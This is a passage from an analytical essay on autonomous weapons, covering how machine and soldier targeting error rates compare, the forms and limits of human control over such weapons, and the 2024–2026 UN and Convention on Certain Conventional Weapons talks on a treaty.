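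The tenfold increase in attacks counts against the machines only if the army makes the extra attacks because they have become easy. The machines in that row kill 500 people wrongly but also hit 9,500 correct targets, while the soldiers hit 800. If the war required 10,000 attacks, soldiers would have killed 2,000 people wrongly. If the army needed only 800 correct hits, machines could achieve them with about 842 attacks and 42 wrongful deaths.

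The share of a machine's targets that are wrong also depends on the proportion of civilians where it is used. Suppose that, on average, a machine correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. On a battlefield with 500 of each, it flags 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 5 per cent of its targets are wrong. In a town where only 50 in every 1,000 people are fighters, it flags 47.5 fighters and 47.5 civilians with the same accuracy, so half of its targets are wrong.

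A soldier would also do worse in the town. If he correctly flags 80 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 20 per cent of civilians, the share of his targets who are civilians rises from 20 per cent on the open battlefield to about 83 per cent in the town. The machine still has a smaller share of wrong targets when both work in the same place. But if one's record on an open battlefield is compared with the other's record in a town, the one on the battlefield will look far better than it should.

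Danaher's figures also leave out bystanders. A machine might always pick the correct man but attack him with a bomb that destroys his neighbours' homes, when a soldier would have used a rifle.

### Whether armies would attack more often

Critics worry that governments will go to war more often if autonomous weapons keep their soldiers safer, because governments lose political support when their own soldiers die. Riesen replies that this objection applies equally to remotely controlled drones, so anyone who accepts drones can't use it against autonomous weapons. Riesen adds that it applies to any technology that protects soldiers, and that critics need evidence that autonomy would be different.

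His first reply is weaker than it looks, because each drone still needs people to fly it and choose its targets, which limits how many attacks an army can make. One operator might launch hundreds of autonomous weapons. The political consequences of an attack might be the same for both, but autonomy removes that limit, and the table shows how much the number of attacks matters. Pfaff adds that being able to blame machines when something goes wrong may also lead commanders to use them more often.

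Using force more often isn't always bad. Howard suggests that autonomous weapons could make it easier for governments to intervene against genocide, or to protect aid convoys without risking soldiers. A government that stays out of a massacre because it fears casualties commits no wrongful killings, but the victims still die. The benefit depends on governments using the weapons for rescues more than for other wars, and there is no strong historical reason to be confident that they would.

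### Comparing like with like

Arkin wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed, and his prototype ran only in simulation. The language-model tests of targeting don't show whether machines would commit fewer wrongs than soldiers, because they took place on computers and gave no officers the same task. The accounts of Minab and Gaza don't settle the question either, because people approved the targets in both, and the number of civilians who died doesn't show how many would have died without the software.

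Useful field evidence would compare civilian harm from attacks with and without autonomy, against similar targets in similar places. This is hard to collect while armies use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, as the ICRC reported in October 2025. A low error rate against radars doesn't show how the same kind of weapon would perform among people in a market. Howard similarly proposes setting standards task by task. A missile that targets tanks may only need to distinguish them from passenger cars, but a robot guarding a checkpoint must make much finer distinctions.

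An army could gather some evidence without letting a machine fire. It could run the targeting software alongside soldiers on real operations, record whom the software would have attacked, and have investigators find out later who those people were. The soldiers would have to decide without seeing the software's choices, so that those choices didn't influence them. The investigators would also need to check the people whom neither the soldiers nor the software chose to attack, since a machine that failed to identify half the fighters could still have a very low rate of wrongful attacks.

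Even this would not show how the weapon behaves after its first shot, when people run, hide or pick up the wounded. And the enemy would have no reason to fool software that can't yet shoot.

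## Human control as a remedy, and what states have agreed

Until there is better evidence about how these weapons behave, the usual proposal is to keep people in control of them. Human control means that people understand a weapon's use of force, limit it and can stop it. According to Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the parties to the debate agree that a person should keep a "meaningful or appropriate" level of control, but it isn't clear what that involves. Definitions usually require a tested and predictable weapon, a trained operator who knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and time to intervene.

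In practice, a person can approve each strike, watch the weapon and stop it, or set limits before launch. These arrangements catch different mistakes.

### Approving each strike

Here the software proposes a target and nothing happens until a person agrees. This is the best arrangement for catching a rule that is too coarse. An officer who saw the girl with the goats on screen could refuse to shoot, even if the law allowed it. The officer would need the authority to spare a lawful target, and superiors who didn't hold it against her.

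False facts are harder to catch, because the officer often sees only the data the software used. A person reportedly made the final decision at Minab too. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. In 40 of those cases, the mistake comes from an old database entry, which the officer's screen also shows. In the other 10, she could spot it in the drone footage. Even if she catches all 10, the other 40 get through unless she checks a separate source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the building.

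A person who approves a target can also supply the moral reason that a machine lacks, if they really consider the case. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which leaves little time to do so.

### Watching, with the power to stop

A supervised weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, it may therefore go ahead unless its designers have programmed it to wait. A weapon that needs an operator's approval to attack would hold fire in the same situation.

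The operator may also have too little time to check each attack. If she watches 20 weapons and each attacks six times an hour, she has 120 attacks an hour to check, or one every 30 seconds. In a real battle, many would come at once. Some defensive weapons leave no time for checking. Schwarz gives the example of the Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun that completes its task within a few seconds. A sailor can switch it off before or after that, but can hardly judge each shot.

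Supervision is more useful against a flaw that many weapons share. If one of them misidentifies a farm tool as a rifle, the operator may be too late to save the farmer, but if she sees the tool beside his body, she can stop the others before they repeat the error. Supervision fails when the operator can't recognize the error even after the strike, for instance because the camera is too far away to show what the farmer was holding.

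It is also a poor way to catch mistakes caused by coarse rules, since an operator with a few seconds will probably check whether a target is lawful and not whether she should spare it. As for reasons, an operator who follows an attack closely and lets it proceed has arguably decided on it, but an operator who was looking at another screen has not.

### Setting limits before launch

A commander can also restrict what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. This works even if the enemy jams the radio. Suppose three civilian lorries an hour drive through an area, and the weapon mistakes 2 per cent of them for military vehicles. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

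over 2 hours: 3 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.12

over 48 hours: 3 × 48 × 0.02 = 2.88

The weapon is equally inaccurate on both missions, but it has far fewer chances to make a mistake on the shorter one. The commander's information is also more likely to be true after two hours than after two days. Limits don't correct false information, though. If the commander believes a valley is empty because of a map made before refugees arrived, a weapon confined to that valley will be among the refugees.

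Limits can prevent the wrongs that somebody foresaw. A weapon that may attack only vehicles can't shoot a child carrying a radio, but it could still fire on an abandoned tank with children inside.

A narrow order also means that the commander's own reason for giving it applies to most of what the weapon does. Armies can combine limits with the other forms of control. For instance, they can let a weapon attack radars at sea within set limits but require human approval for any attack on land.

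### Schwarz's doubts about the person in charge

Schwarz doubts that a formal power to refuse is enough. She argues that in systems that keep a person in the process, the surrounding technology weakens that person's moral judgement. She thinks an operator is better understood as one part of a system of sensors, software and screens, which affects what the operator notices and which choices they consider. This differs from the common view of weapons as neutral tools that do whatever their users want.

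Part of the argument comes from psychology. Schwarz draws on a briefing by Noel Sharkey that separates slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they fit limited information into a familiar story, play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. They tend to reason this way when they work with computers. Studies have repeatedly found "automation bias", a tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for information that contradicts it, especially when time is short. People also treat a sophisticated machine as the expert and themselves as novices.

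Schwarz also thinks operators know too little about how the software reaches its answers. She describes a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background of the picture, since the wolves were usually on snow. Someone who didn't know this wouldn't know when to distrust it. She says that if a human commander orders an attack that seems to single out people with darker skin, an operator who knows his background and prejudices may realise the order should be challenged. The same operator might not notice a similar bias in the software's data.

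Speed may also weaken human control. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software lists "objects of interest" and a person chooses from them. An Army engineer compared the software to an extra soldier in the tank. Schwarz thinks such systems push people towards action rather than deliberation. An officer shown a list of six vehicles may think about which to hit first without considering whether to attack at all.

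She concludes that nobody can guarantee the conditions for moral judgement with such weapons, and she fears that soldiers will lose the skill without practice. She still considers "meaningful human control" useful as a legal idea because it preserves a minimum of human involvement and counters the claim that full autonomy is inevitable.

Her argument is convincing when a missile is seconds away. It is weaker for a building that has been on file for years, where the hurry comes from the army's own timetable, which a general could change. Automation bias is a tendency, and the studies she cites don't show that people can never overcome it. The comparison with the commander seems too generous to commanders, since soldiers often obey officers they have barely met.

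### Whether training and design can restore judgement

Schwarz considers whether training and long experience with a particular system might solve the problem. She answers that AI systems need frequent updates and adjustments, so operators may never form an accurate idea of how their system behaves or when it is likely to fail. This is a good objection to training operators only once. An army could retrain them after each major update or release updates less often, although the second option would leave it using software with known faults for longer.

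Design could do more than training. The screen could show the date of every source, and it could present the evidence and record the operator's own judgement before revealing the software's. The army could also test her by mixing in false targets that the weapon would never attack. Suppose it hides 20 of these among 500 proposals a week. If she rejects 18, the army has some reason to trust her approval of the others, but if she rejects only four, it has little. An army could then measure part of what Schwarz and her opponents disagree about, although the false targets would only test for mistakes that somebody had thought of.

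All of this takes time, and armies buy the software partly to save time. If each check takes ten minutes, six people working ten hours a day could check 360 targets a day, enough for many campaigns. But they would need about 103 days to check the 37,000 people that Lavender reportedly marked. An army that wants to attack on that scale within weeks has to hire many more reviewers or accept much less thorough checks.

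### What the Red Cross and governments want

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and those that target people. It also wants legal limits on the rest. The case for banning unpredictable weapons depends mainly on reliability and law, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't comply with the rules of distinction or proportionality. A permanent ban on targeting people needs a moral argument as well, since machines may get better at recognising fighters. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) covers a joint appeal in August and quotes a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

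UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Leo XIV also support the moral argument. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) reports that both urged stricter rules to stop weapons from making life-and-death decisions without human intervention.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have led the recent push for a treaty. Supporters of a treaty argue mostly from law. They say the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, according to the legal news site Jurist. Some governments also make the moral argument. In a UN debate in 2023, Egypt's representative said that algorithms must never have full control over decisions to kill or harm people. Computer Weekly also quotes Egypt as saying that an algorithm might be able to determine what is legal but never what is ethical, which is very close to the objection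 that a machine can get morality superficially right.

Russia says that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its legal argument has some force, because a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters is already unlawful to use among civilians. But Egypt's complaint also covers killings that the law permits, which Russia's argument doesn't address.

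The United States prefers non-binding norms, and the Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons. A national policy can be stricter than a treaty that needs nearly every state's agreement, and an army can put it into practice sooner. But the government that wrote it can also change it alone. The American preference, as Jurist describes it, concerns the legal form of the rules and doesn't address whether a machine could exercise moral judgement.

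### The votes in New York

Most governments have repeatedly voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the figures for 2024. Stop Killer Robots reported the committee's vote in 2025, and the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives the final vote.

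| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 163 states in favour in the October 2026 vote (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That is seven more than in the committee a year earlier.

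These totals can overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions aren't binding and a state that votes for one hasn't promised to join a treaty. The 2025 text called on states to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", which a government can support while hoping that negotiations never start. The few states opposed also include some with large armies. Russia and India voted against the 2023 resolution, along with Belarus, Mali and Niger, while China, Israel, Iran and five others abstained.

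### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The treaty talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and it has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so one country can block a decision all the others support. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule to hold up progress. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) named the same four countries as opponents of binding rules when the latest conference began.

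The talks had made some progress before then. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it over several sessions. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from this text. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries agreed on 5 September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons.

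In October the seven states leading the push asked for 25 days of negotiations during 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Their proposal only set up the talks, in which negotiators were to build on the September text. It contained no specific bans, as Løvold (2026) explained in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. In a video message, Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

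*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's text then shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account are second-hand because the decisive meeting was closed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

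At around two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The expert group has a two-year mandate, covering 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Schwarz called the result a "damp squib" that threatens human control and human life.

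The change of verb, which states argued over all night, may matter less than it seems, because Russia would have kept its veto over the final text even if the mandate had said "negotiate". Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably worse for the treaty's supporters, because the group could now satisfy its mandate with a list of good practices. The mandate still keeps the subject on the agenda and does not prevent the group from drafting bans.

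Løvold thinks states that want protection will have to seek it outside the convention. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the convention, is a precedent, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might attract many members. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published an announcement headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates the support, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Such a treaty would bind its members and might make the weapons less respectable, but the armies most likely to build them could still do so.

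### Targets that a person has approved

The scope of any new agreement will also depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. People reportedly approved the targets in both Minab and Gaza, so a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention would not have covered the software used in either place. An army could comply with such a treaty by adding an officer who approves whatever the software proposes.

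Negotiators could prevent this by defining control by what the person does. They could require the approver to have a source of information besides the software's recommendation, enough time to examine it and the authority to refuse. Inspectors would find these conditions much harder to verify than the presence of a person at a screen. If armies agreed to share their logs, inspectors could check how long each approval took and how often officers refused. A refusal rate close to zero would be suspicious, though it might also mean that the software was very good.
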